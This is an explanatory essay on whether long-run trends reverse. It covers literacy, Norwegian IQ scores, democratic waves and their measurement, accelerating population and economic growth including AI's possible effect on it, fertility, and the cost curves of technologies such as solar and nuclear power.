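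The share of people in the world who can read at all is still rising, but literacy can rise even when teaching gets worse. *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World* (2022) shows that over half a century, schools in developing countries taught less effectively, with outright declines in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, yet literacy rose a great deal because many more children went to school. For example, if 40 per cent of a country's children attend school and 80 per cent of those learn to read, 32 per cent of all children become literate. If attendance then rises to 90 per cent and the success rate drops to 60 per cent, the literate share rises to 54 per cent.

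Whether the literacy trend has reversed depends on the measure. Basic reading has been spreading for a long time and still is. The falling scores measure a harder skill, have been collected for a much shorter time, and come mostly from countries where basic reading can't spread much further.

### Brothers and the fall in Norwegian IQ scores

IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and have since fallen in some of them. Norway has unusually good evidence on why, because its army tested nearly every young man. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) uses the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose with birth year until about 1975 and then declined.

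One study compared the test scores of brothers. If the national average had fallen because less able parents were having more children, or because immigrants scored lower, the mix of families would have changed, but younger brothers should still have scored about as well as older ones, apart from small effects of birth order. Instead, the differences between brothers reproduced the whole pattern of the rise, the turning point and the fall. This is strong evidence against explanations based on genes or on which families have children. The remaining possible causes are things that can change between two brothers' childhoods, such as schools, health or what teenagers do in their spare time. The test may also have suited later generations less well.

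PISA doesn't match siblings, so researchers can't repeat this comparison for reading. The Norwegian dates rule out smartphones, a popular explanation for the IQ decline. Men born around 1975 took the conscription test at about 18 or 19, in the early to mid-1990s, more than a decade before the smartphone.

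## The spread of democracy and its retreats

English literacy stalled after two centuries of growth but didn't collapse. Democracy, by contrast, spread for about a century until the 1920s, and by 1942 more than half of the world's democracies had disappeared.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the standard account of this history in *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991). He divided it into waves, in which many countries became democracies, and reverse waves, in which many stopped being democracies.

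| Years | Direction | Democracies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1820s–1926 | First wave | 29 |
| 1922–1942 | First retreat | 12 |
| 1940s–1962 | Second wave | 36 |
| 1960–1975 | Second retreat | 30 |
| 1974–1990 | Third wave, still running when Huntington wrote | about 60 |

The dates overlap because some countries were still becoming democracies when democracy had begun to fail in others. Huntington's test for the early democracies was lenient. According to the website E-International Relations, a country needed regular elections, a government answerable for its actions, and votes for at least half of its men. The United States therefore qualified in 1828, when it still had slavery and women couldn't vote.

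The first wave ended abruptly in 1922, when Benito Mussolini came to power in Italy and the retreat began. At that point, the Lindy rule would have given a century-old trend a 9 per cent chance of ending within ten years. By 1942 the number of democracies had fallen to 12. Extending the first wave's average pace would have given about 34 for that year, and a fully damped forecast would have stayed at 29.

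Although the trend was old, most of the democracies in it were young. Seventeen countries democratised after 1910, and only four of them stayed democratic through the retreat. The figures imply that about eight of the dozen older democracies survived, and some of the others, such as the Netherlands, fell to German invasion. A forecaster who considered the age of each democracy as well as the age of the trend would have had good reason to worry.

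The trend also looks different when democracies are measured as a share of all countries. By Huntington's figures, the share was 45 per cent in 1922, 20 per cent in 1942, 32 per cent in 1962 and 25 per cent in the early 1970s. The second wave produced a record number of democracies, but their share stayed below its 1922 level because the number of countries had grown from about 64 to about 112.

### Measuring democracy since 1974

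The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg maintains the largest dataset on democracy, with records going back to 1789. Some entries are facts, such as who has the legal right to vote. For others, such as whether an election was free and fair, several experts on the country each give a rating on a scale. A statistical model estimates how strict each expert is, adjusts the ratings accordingly, and combines them into a score with a margin of error. The institute's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and parliaments to restrain the government.

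The world average democracy score depends on how much each country counts. In a world with one country of a billion people and nine countries of ten million each, the large country's score might fall from 0.6 to 0.3 while each small country's score rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The average across countries would then rise from 0.42 to 0.435, but the average weighted by population would fall from 0.58 to 0.31.

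Something similar has happened in the real world, as Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy Report 2026*:

| Weighting | Peak | Fall from peak to 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

By the first two measures, democracy has been declining for 13 or 22 years, so it passes the ten-year test for a reversal. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, and they don't think progress in the Seychelles makes up for decline in India. This is a reasonable way to describe how people live, but it makes the average depend heavily on India, which has almost 1.5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. India's score has fallen by 0.31 since 2008, which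 accounts for nearly half of the fall in the population-weighted average but only about 4 per cent of the fall in the average that counts countries equally.

The institute also sorts countries into democracies and autocracies. At the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74 per cent of people lived in autocracies. If India counted as a democracy, that share would be about 56 per cent. Twenty-one countries are close enough to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95, so it isn't certain which group is larger.

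### Whether the experts have become gloomier

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suspect that part of the measured decline comes from experts becoming stricter. News coverage of failing democracies has grown, and an expert who would have called an election fair in 1995 might hesitate to say the same of an identical one today. V-Dem's model corrects for some experts being stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays constant. If they all become stricter together, democracy will appear to decline even if it hasn't.

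Little and Meng therefore collected facts that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. Ruling parties were losing about as often as they had around 2000. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply to their critics, they say nobody has disputed this finding. Their combined index is mostly flat, with a slight dip at the end, while V-Dem's scores show a modest decline.

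Researchers from the V-Dem project replied that supposedly objective measures also involve judgement, and that a focus on elections misses losses of civil liberties. They also found that experts who revised their ratings had not become more pessimistic. Other researchers found no sign that experts gave lower ratings if they were more interested in the work or had just seen particular events. Little and Meng welcome these tests but point out that none directly checks for a slow change in everyone's standards.

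In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building a democracy score from observable facts. They interpreted the result as evidence of decline, but the trend was almost identical to Little and Meng's, and the changes were well within the margin of error.

Little and Meng also ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer. Voters may be punishing them for it. The quality of transfers of power may also have changed. DRG Links' *Indicators of democratic decline?* describes research that found fewer "clean" transfers, meaning those without violent protests or other irregularities. A country can also lose other parts of democracy without its elections getting worse. In the United States, V-Dem's measure of how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third in 2025, while its measures of elections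 stayed stable.

One of Little and Meng's objections was that claims of decline rested on changes too small to be statistically significant. In the 2026 data, however, the fall in the average country's score has been significant since 2020. But the margin of error comes from the same model as the scores, so it doesn't allow for a shared change in standards. Such a change could explain much of the fall, which is only 10 per cent. The fall is larger when countries are weighted by population, and so harder to explain this way, although the big countries behind it also get some of the most alarming news coverage.

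### What came before the retreats

Economic crises don't explain the timing of democracy's retreats well. Mussolini took power seven years before the crash of 1929, so the Great Depression can't have started the interwar retreat, though it helped Hitler. The population-weighted average peaked five years before the financial crisis of 2008, while the average country's score peaked four years after it.

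Economic crises threaten elected governments and dictatorships alike, so a forecaster also can't tell from a crisis whether countries will move toward democracy or away from it. Huntington lists the economic failures of dictatorships among the causes of the third wave, because rulers who had justified their power by their results had little other claim to it.

Democracy also often retreats after a leader takes office legally and then weakens the institutions that could remove him. Mussolini and Hitler did this. After Viktor Orbán's government came to power in Hungary in 2010, it gradually dismantled checks on its power and restricted the press. Of the 44 countries that V-Dem classed as becoming less democratic in 2025, 32 had increased media censorship, and roughly half had weakened elections or checks and balances. Countries also become less democratic in other ways. Soldiers seized power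 in Burkina Faso and Niger, and Kuwait's emir suspended parliament.

Censorship is less useful as a warning than these figures suggest, because the index includes press freedom, so a fall in press freedom already lowers the democracy score. Censorship also gave little warning of the worldwide turn. In 2005, two years after the population-weighted peak, freedom of expression was getting worse in only seven countries and improving in 25. By 2025 it was getting worse in 44 and improving in 11.

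Changes in the balance of power between states fit the waves better. Many new democracies appeared after the democratic powers won the First World War, and the second wave began with the Allied victory in 1945. The number of countries becoming more democratic peaked at 73 in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. The interwar retreat coincided with the rise of fascist powers, and the present one with the rise of China. But the retreat of the 1960s doesn't fit, because the United States remained the strongest power.

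None of this would have let anyone predict when the third wave would end. In 1991 Huntington wrote that social science could not establish whether the wave was near its beginning or its end. He did notice that one of its causes, the Catholic Church's turn against authoritarian governments in the 1960s, could contribute little more. About three-quarters of the countries that democratised between 1974 and 1989 were mainly Catholic, and few Catholic dictatorships were left. The wave continued anyway, because communist governments were collapsing. The Lindy rule did rather well. In 1990 the wave was 16 years old, so the rule's median forecast for its end was 2006, between the two peaks of 2003 and 2012.

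### How often democracy recovers

A new wave of democracy followed each of the two earlier worldwide retreats, but two cases are too few to give a base rate. Individual countries provide many more cases, though the rate depends on what counts as a recovery.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the most hopeful figures. Of the retreats since 1900, 48 per cent turned into recoveries, rising to 70 per cent in the last 30 years. In 93 per cent of these recoveries, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. But many of these countries were never democracies. A harsh dictatorship that becomes harsher and then returns to where it started counts as a recovery. A policy brief from the V-Dem Institute gives a much lower figure for retreats that began in democracies. Over the last 30 years, democracy broke down and was then restored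 in 42 per cent of them.

The share is lower still when elected governments gradually weaken democracy. Somer and McCoy (2026) studied 25 countries where this has happened since 1990. Only four regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. The other three, Poland, Guatemala and Czechia, began recovering in 2021 or later, too recently to have kept it that long. Some of the remaining 21 may still recover, so the figure of four out of 25 is provisional.

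Democratic recoveries have also become less durable. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that returned to democracy after a spell of authoritarian rule. Before 1994, 82 per cent of these recoveries lasted at least five years. Since then, only about one in ten has. The two that lasted that long, in Mali and Malawi, had both ended by the sixth year.

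Part of the explanation is that authoritarian leaders leave laws and loyal officials behind. In Poland, judges and a president allied with the former ruling party obstructed the new government's reforms. New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. However, the comparison with earlier decades isn't entirely fair, because some earlier recoveries followed a foreign occupation or a military coup. Restoring an elected government after an invader leaves is a different task from repairing courts that an elected government has packed.

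### A rising trend or repeated waves

In *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, Randahl (2025) asks whether a process with stable underlying rules could have produced the historical record of democracy, as Clauset did for war. Randahl's model simulates every independent country month by month from the 1790s to 2023. Each month, a country may have a coup or another change of regime, which makes large changes in its democracy score more likely. Changes can also spread to neighbours. The model leaves out outside influences such as economic growth and technology.

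Across 1,000 simulated histories, waves appeared without any change in the rules, and in roughly the same number as in the real record. New regimes are fragile and changes spread between countries, so movements in one direction tend to build on themselves. But only 1.4 per cent of the simulations included a decline after 2000 as large as the real one. Randahl calls this rare but plausible, although it is well below the usual 5 per cent threshold. However, Randahl tested this period because a retreat was under way, and the chance of a decline that large at some point in two centuries would be higher. The model explains why democracy moves in waves better than it explains why the present retreat is so large.

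Democracy has clearly spread over two centuries. The number of democracies reached 29 in the first wave, 36 in the second and, by V-Dem's count, 95 in 2016. According to Re: Russia, no retreat has returned the world to where the preceding wave began. But the retreats together take up about half of the years since 1922, so for forecasts of a decade or two, "repeated waves" is a better description than "growth with brief interruptions".

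If democracy follows a rising trend with interruptions, it should return to its old path and soon pass its previous peak, but if it moves in waves, the present retreat could continue for years and the next advance may not set a record. In Randahl's median projection, the world passes its 2010 peak in 2042, but in about a third of the simulations it doesn't do so before 2100. The two completed retreats lasted 20 and 15 years, and two cases are too few to predict when this one will end. A forecaster asked whether the world will be more democratic in 2036 than in 2026 should start close to even odds, however long democracy had been spreading.

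## Economic growth and population: the acceleration that stopped

As far back as the estimates go, population and the world economy tended to grow faster the larger they became. Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s and then slowed, and the world economy's growth also stopped accelerating. World population is still rising, so it has not retreated as democracy has at times.

The population is therefore still growing, but its growth rate has switched from rising to falling. Even so, the failed forecasts were very wrong, because extrapolating an accelerating trend produces absurd numbers within decades.

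### The arithmetic of accelerating growth

A simple equation describes this kind of growth:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here *Y* is the size of the population or economy, dY/dt is the amount it adds per year, and *a* sets the overall pace. Dividing dY/dt by *Y* gives the growth rate, aY^b. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is always *a*, and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

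Suppose an economy is growing at 1 per cent a year today:

| | b = 0 | b = 0.55 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 69 years | 58 years | 50 years |
| Second doubling | 69 years | 39 years | 25 years |
| Third doubling | 69 years | 27 years | 12.5 years |
| Fourth doubling | 69 years | 18 years | 6.25 years |
| All later doublings included | no limit | 182 years | 100 years |

In the last column, the doubling times of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on never add up to more than 100 years. The economy would double infinitely many times within a century, so its size would become infinite on a definite date. The number of years until that date is 1/(*b* × the present growth rate).

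In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced, mostly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A population can't become infinite, so the equation had to fail before then. The population growth rate began to fall within ten years.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains why growth might have sped up for so long. He assumes that technology limits population, because for most of history people had more children whenever they could feed them. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are.

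An invention takes the same effort to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A better plough that raises harvests by 1 per cent does so on every farm that adopts it. A population twice as large should produce twice as many ideas, and since each idea helps everyone, technology should improve at twice the percentage rate. Food supply and population then also grow twice as fast. This is the equation above with *b* equal to 1.

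Kremer tested the theory on population estimates that go back a million years. The last column here gives the growth rates on the straight line that fits all the data best:

| Period beginning | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
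| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.82% | 1.32% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1970 | 3,693 | 1.86% | 1.93% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The table omits the worst centuries, such as the 1300s, when the Black Death shrank the world's population. Kremer's line still describes two thousand years fairly well with a single rule.

A second test uses places that lost contact with each other. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. By about 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked even mainland Australian tools such as the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer notes that the four regions still inhabited had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in order of size by luck. This is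 suggestive, but four regions is a very small sample, and they differed in many ways besides size, such as which animals people could domesticate.

### Roodman's projection

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applied a similar equation to the value of everything the world produces. The estimates run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

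Roodman added random shocks, so that an epidemic or a lucky invention in one century affects all the centuries after it. The shocks greatly affect the timing of takeoff. In twenty simulated histories in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), one economy takes off by 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000.

The best estimate of *b* was 0.55. Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that this would never happen was about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes that the equation is correct, and growth in recent decades gives good reason to doubt it. With *b* at 0.55 and 28 years to go, the formula for the date implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Its most recent doubling had taken 19 years, an average of 3.7 per cent a year.

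The projected date also depends on the data. When Roodman used another economist's estimates of past output and stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2022.

In the nineteenth century, economic growth was faster than Roodman's equation predicts, and since about 1960 it has been slower. When Roodman fitted the equation to data from before 1820 and simulated the years up to then, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. The equation fits the very long run but misses the two largest changes of the last two centuries. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It could speed up again, or collapse if it destroys resources it depends on.

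### What happened in the 1960s

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The fertility rate fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. If Kremer's line still held, today's population of about 8.2 billion would be growing by 4.3 per cent a year.

Kremer attributes the change to rising incomes, which the theory can explain. No war or famine caused it. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, people become richer as well as more numerous. Richer families then choose to have fewer children, which ends the acceleration.

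In 2019 Scott Alexander, the defender of the Lindy rule, used this to argue that world economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960 because population growth did. In his account, machines had replaced a lot of human labour by then but couldn't invent anything, so extra wealth no longer produced a matching number of extra inventors. The dates fit, but they are also the main evidence for his account. The break looks sharp in Alexander's chart partly because the axis counts years backwards from 2020. A reader found that counting from 2050 or 2100 put the latest points much closer to the earlier trend line.

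World population growth was at a record high in the 1960s, well above Kremer's line, but growth had already slowed in the richest countries. In the United States, it fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, and much of that decline came before world growth began to fall. This early warning did not show in the world figures because most people lived in countries that were still poor.

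The break was also hard to confirm afterwards. Kremer tested for one at 1970, using data up to 1990. A cruder version of the test found a break, but the version that allowed for the uneven spacing of the data found little evidence of one. Two decades of slower growth were not yet enough to distinguish a break from the noise in a million years of data.

### Whether the old acceleration was real

Kremer took most of the population figures from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and Roodman's output series also relies on it. McEvedy and Jones admitted that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows how much they guessed. They gave Austria exactly 250,000 more people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly by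 arguing that it fitted the rising curve they thought population should follow.

McEvedy and Jones guessed the early figures with an exponential curve in mind, so using them as proof of that curve would be circular. But an exponential curve has a constant growth rate, so their guesses should have hidden an acceleration rather than created one, as Kremer also points out. The more serious problem is that the early figures contain very little information.

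In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a steady acceleration since the first farmers.

The early acceleration in population growth depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 per cent a year from then to 1500. If the world had 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, those rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman allows for an error of 75 per cent either way in that year's figure.

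A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but points out that growth clearly kept speeding up after 1500, when the data are better, and that explaining growth as a few separate jumps takes more assumptions than explaining it as one continuous process. In another comment, Roodman adds that growth needn't rise in strict proportion to size, as it must in Kremer's theory, because any *b* above zero leads to the same explosive result. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

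The acceleration between 1700 and the 1960s is well established, but any earlier acceleration is doubtful. The start date affects the Lindy rule's estimate of how likely the trend was, in 1960, to end within ten years. The estimate is less than 0.1 per cent if the trend began with farming, about 12,000 years ago, and about 4 per cent if it began around 1700.

### The trend that carried on

While population growth rose and fell, income per person in the United States grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1820, or nearly 2 per cent from the 1870s. At 1.7 per cent, income multiplies almost thirtyfold in two centuries. As with Denmark, the growth rate was ordinary at the start, so regression to the mean gave no reason to expect a slowdown, and the example was chosen partly because its growth lasted.

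The steadiness of this growth is still odd. If ideas drive growth and more researchers produce more ideas, growth should have sped up as the number of researchers rose. The economist Charles Jones proposed that each advance makes the next one harder to find. A simple version of this idea is:

Growth rate of technology = research effort/A^β

*A* is the level of technology, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. (The formula leaves out a constant.) If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth holds steady only if research effort rises β times as fast as technology.

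Roodman reports that Bloom, Jones and two colleagues put β at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, technology can improve by 1 per cent a year only if research effort grows by 3.1 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years. American population growth has been falling for two centuries, so it can't have supplied that increase. The extra effort had to come from employing a larger share of people in research, and from other countries.

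The line looks smooth because two large changes roughly cancelled out, and no well-established theory explains why they should. Roodman notes that standard growth models produce a constant rate only because economists build one in. The share of people who do research also can't rise forever, so two hundred years of steady growth is weaker evidence about the next hundred than it seems.

### A reversal that later data undid

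Birth rates in rich countries had long been low, but *Advances in development reverse fertility declines* (Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, 2009), published in *Nature*, reported a recovery. The study compared birth rates with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. More development was associated with lower birth rates up to an index of about 0.86, as demographers had long known, but with higher birth rates above that level. The researchers expected that further development was "likely to reverse fertility declines" in the most advanced countries, according to National Geographic's *Fertility rates climb back up in the most developed countries*.

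Their data ended in 2005. In *A decade of TFR declines suggests no relationship between development and sub-replacement*, Gaddy (2021) followed the 27 countries that had reached a high level of development by 2000. Their fertility rates rose by an average of 0.11 children per woman between 2000 and 2010, then fell by 0.16 by 2018. Apart from Israel, only Czechia and Germany had a noticeable increase after 2010. Across a wider group of 40 countries, Gaddy found no clear relationship between further development and fertility.

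A follow-up paper, *High development and fertility* (Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, 2011), had limited the claim to countries where men and women were relatively equal. Gaddy found that the claim didn't hold even with this condition.

Critics had doubted the usual fertility rate well before the new data arrived, because it adds up the births of a single year and so drops when women postpone having children. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year. About a tenth of each year's births move to later years, and the measured rate falls to 1.8. When the postponement stops, the rate returns to 2.0, although no woman has had more children. Myrskylä and colleagues calculated that changes in timing explained only part of the rise, while other demographers thought that almost none of it remained after such corrections. Another team couldn't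 reproduce the 2009 result after the United Nations changed the formula for its development index.

The rise in fertility in the 2000s lasted about ten years in some countries, so it nearly passes the ten-year test for a reversal. But fertility then fell again, and by 2024 the OECD average was well below its 2004 level. A forecaster in 2009 would have done better to treat the rise as a probable interruption of a much longer decline. The fall in world population growth is much better established, as it has now lasted more than fifty years.

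### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Before the 1960s, societies turned extra output into extra people, some of whom had new ideas. If AI systems can do research, money can again buy more researchers, without waiting for children to grow up. Alexander made this argument in 2019. A colleague of Roodman's reaches a similar view in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, arguing that models in which ideas get harder to find are consistent with growth that hasn't risen since 1880, but predict acceleration if more output again leads to more idea producers.

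Roodman shows how quickly such a loop could work. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input grows from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

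The growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't by itself prevent explosive growth. In Roodman's fuller model, growth still explodes as long as β is below 10, even with a fixed supply of natural resources. Roodman estimated a β of about 4 from American data, measuring research by spending.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. In Roodman's model, investment can expand every input except natural resources, and plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Roodman acknowledges that if an important enough input grows at its own fixed rate, it can limit the whole economy to steady growth. Research may well have inputs like that, since drug trials have to wait for the disease to respond and laboratories take time to build.

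Suppose AI does nine-tenths of research work almost instantly, but the last tenth takes as long as it does now. Research then becomes only ten times faster. With β at 3.1, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would raise growth for a time, but growth would then return to its old rate, leaving technology only about 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That would be an enormous gain in human terms. But for growth to keep accelerating, as it did before the 1960s, AI and the machines it controls would have to speed up the last tenth as well.

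## Technology costs that stopped falling

American incomes rose steadily for two centuries only because people kept finding cheaper ways to make things, but the costs of individual technologies have followed much less uniform paths. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that coal cost about as much in the early 2010s as in 1890, after inflation. The price of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. American nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive since the first commercial nuclear plant opened, also in 1956.

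### Moore's rule and Wright's rule

Forecasters usually describe falling costs with one of two rules. Moore's rule generalises Moore's law and makes the cost fall by the same fraction every year. Wright's rule, which dates from 1936, makes it fall by the same fraction each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

Moore: cost = starting cost × e^(μt)

Wright: cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)^(−b)

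Here *t* is the number of years, and μ (mu) is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. A product that costs $100 after 1,000 units have been made will cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000.

If total output doubles every two years, this product also gets about 11 per cent cheaper every year, so both rules give the same forecast. The forecasts differ when production slows. If orders drop and the next doubling takes eight years, Wright's rule predicts a 20 per cent fall in cost over that period, while Moore's predicts 59 per cent.

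*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's rule has been only slightly more accurate in practice. The two rules usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster gains little by checking one against the other.

### Testing the rules on past data

Farmer and Lafond use Moore's rule but treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the log cost changes by a constant average amount (the drift) plus a random shock whose effect persists. Forecasts therefore start from the latest cost rather than from a trend line fitted to the whole record, so an unexpected drop in cost after a breakthrough, or a rise after a setback, shifts every later forecast in the same direction.

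The size of the likely error depends on *K*, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost. For solar modules *K* is 0.15, so a typical year's change is about 15 per cent away from the average. A forecast for τ (tau) years ahead can go wrong in two ways. First, τ new shocks will accumulate, which adds *K*²τ to the expected squared error. Second, the forecaster has estimated the drift from only *m* yearly changes. That estimate has a squared error of *K*²/*m*, and the mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which adds *K*²τ²/*m*. Together:

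Expected squared error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

| Years of data (*m*) | Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Misjudged drift (τ²/*m*) | Sum | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.2*K* |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 2.9*K* |

The second forecast extends only one year further ahead, but its squared error is 71 per cent larger, mostly because seven years of data give a poor estimate of the drift. For solar modules, the typical error is a factor of 1.4 for the first forecast and 1.55 for the second.

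Those figures are too optimistic for two reasons. The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, and doing so multiplies the squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 1.15 for sixteen years of data and 1.5 for seven. Real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. With both corrections, the typical errors for solar modules are factors of about 1.7 and 2.1.

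To test the method, Farmer and Lafond forecast costs up to twenty years ahead from past dates, using only the previous six years of data each time. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Forecasts also improved when they used more years of data, up to 16 years, the most they could test properly. If drifts often changed, old data would have made the forecasts worse, so this is evidence against damping a technology's cost trend by default. There was some sign that progress more than eleven years ahead was slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to test this.

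The selection of technologies makes the method look better than it would have been in practice. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop. Costs rose on average for only two of the 66, nuclear power and crude oil, and oil's rise was tiny. But many of the series covered only 15 or 20 years, and the researchers used whatever data they could find.

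The model helps in judging whether a price rise signals a change in the trend. Solar module prices fell by about 10 per cent a year, with a volatility (*K*) of 0.15. At those rates, prices should rise in about one year in four even if the trend never changes. But Farmer and Lafond gave only a 5 per cent chance that prices in 2030 would be at or above their 2013 level.

Fast-improving technologies also tend to be more erratic, so a steep trend is no easier to forecast than a gentle one. In the fitted relationship, a technology that improves by 10 per cent a year has a *K* of about 0.10, and one that improves by 50 per cent a year (on the log scale) has a *K* of about 0.40.

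### Nuclear power

In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) studied seven countries that built 58 per cent of the world's power reactors. Reactor costs fell quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then rose quickly as construction stalled. This was a real reversal, but the downward trend was little more than a decade old.

Neither Moore's rule nor Wright's, as people normally use them, allows for such a rise in costs. Experts did no better, underestimating American nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond.

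Statistical studies of American reactors mostly attribute the rise in costs to complexity. Builders moved to larger designs, which took longer to finish and needed closer supervision by regulators. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* describes how delays and costs jumped after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By Lang's dates, costs had turned upward years before the accident, so it can't have started the rise. Some of the extra money also made a reactor from 1985 safer than one from 1968, so the cost of nuclear power at a fixed level of safety rose by less than the raw cost did.

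Reactor costs also rose in France, which should have avoided many of America's problems because it had central decision-making, highly standardised designs and stable regulation, and built its reactors fairly quickly. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, rose about 3.5-fold between the units installed in 1974 and those built after 1990. Grubler calls this negative learning by doing, because costs rose as builders gained experience.

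France's national audit office later published better figures. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used them and concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the rise in costs. Later reactors were still more expensive, but costs fell as builders gained experience with reactors of the same size and type, and rose when they moved to a new and larger design. This explanation also fits the United States, where one-off designs were common.

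The widest study is *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected costs for 349 reactors. Earlier work concentrated on the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s and covered only 26 per cent of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet*, the 2016 study shows that costs were fairly stable in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India. The institute favours nuclear power, and two of the study's three authors worked there.

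In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accuse the study of choosing data selectively and ignoring known problems with the French figures. They also object to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Interest adds more to the bill when construction takes longer. If a builder spends the same total, spread evenly, and pays 8 per cent interest a year, interest adds about 22 per cent over 5 years and 64 per cent over 12. The slower plant costs 35 per cent more, even though the two have the same overnight cost.

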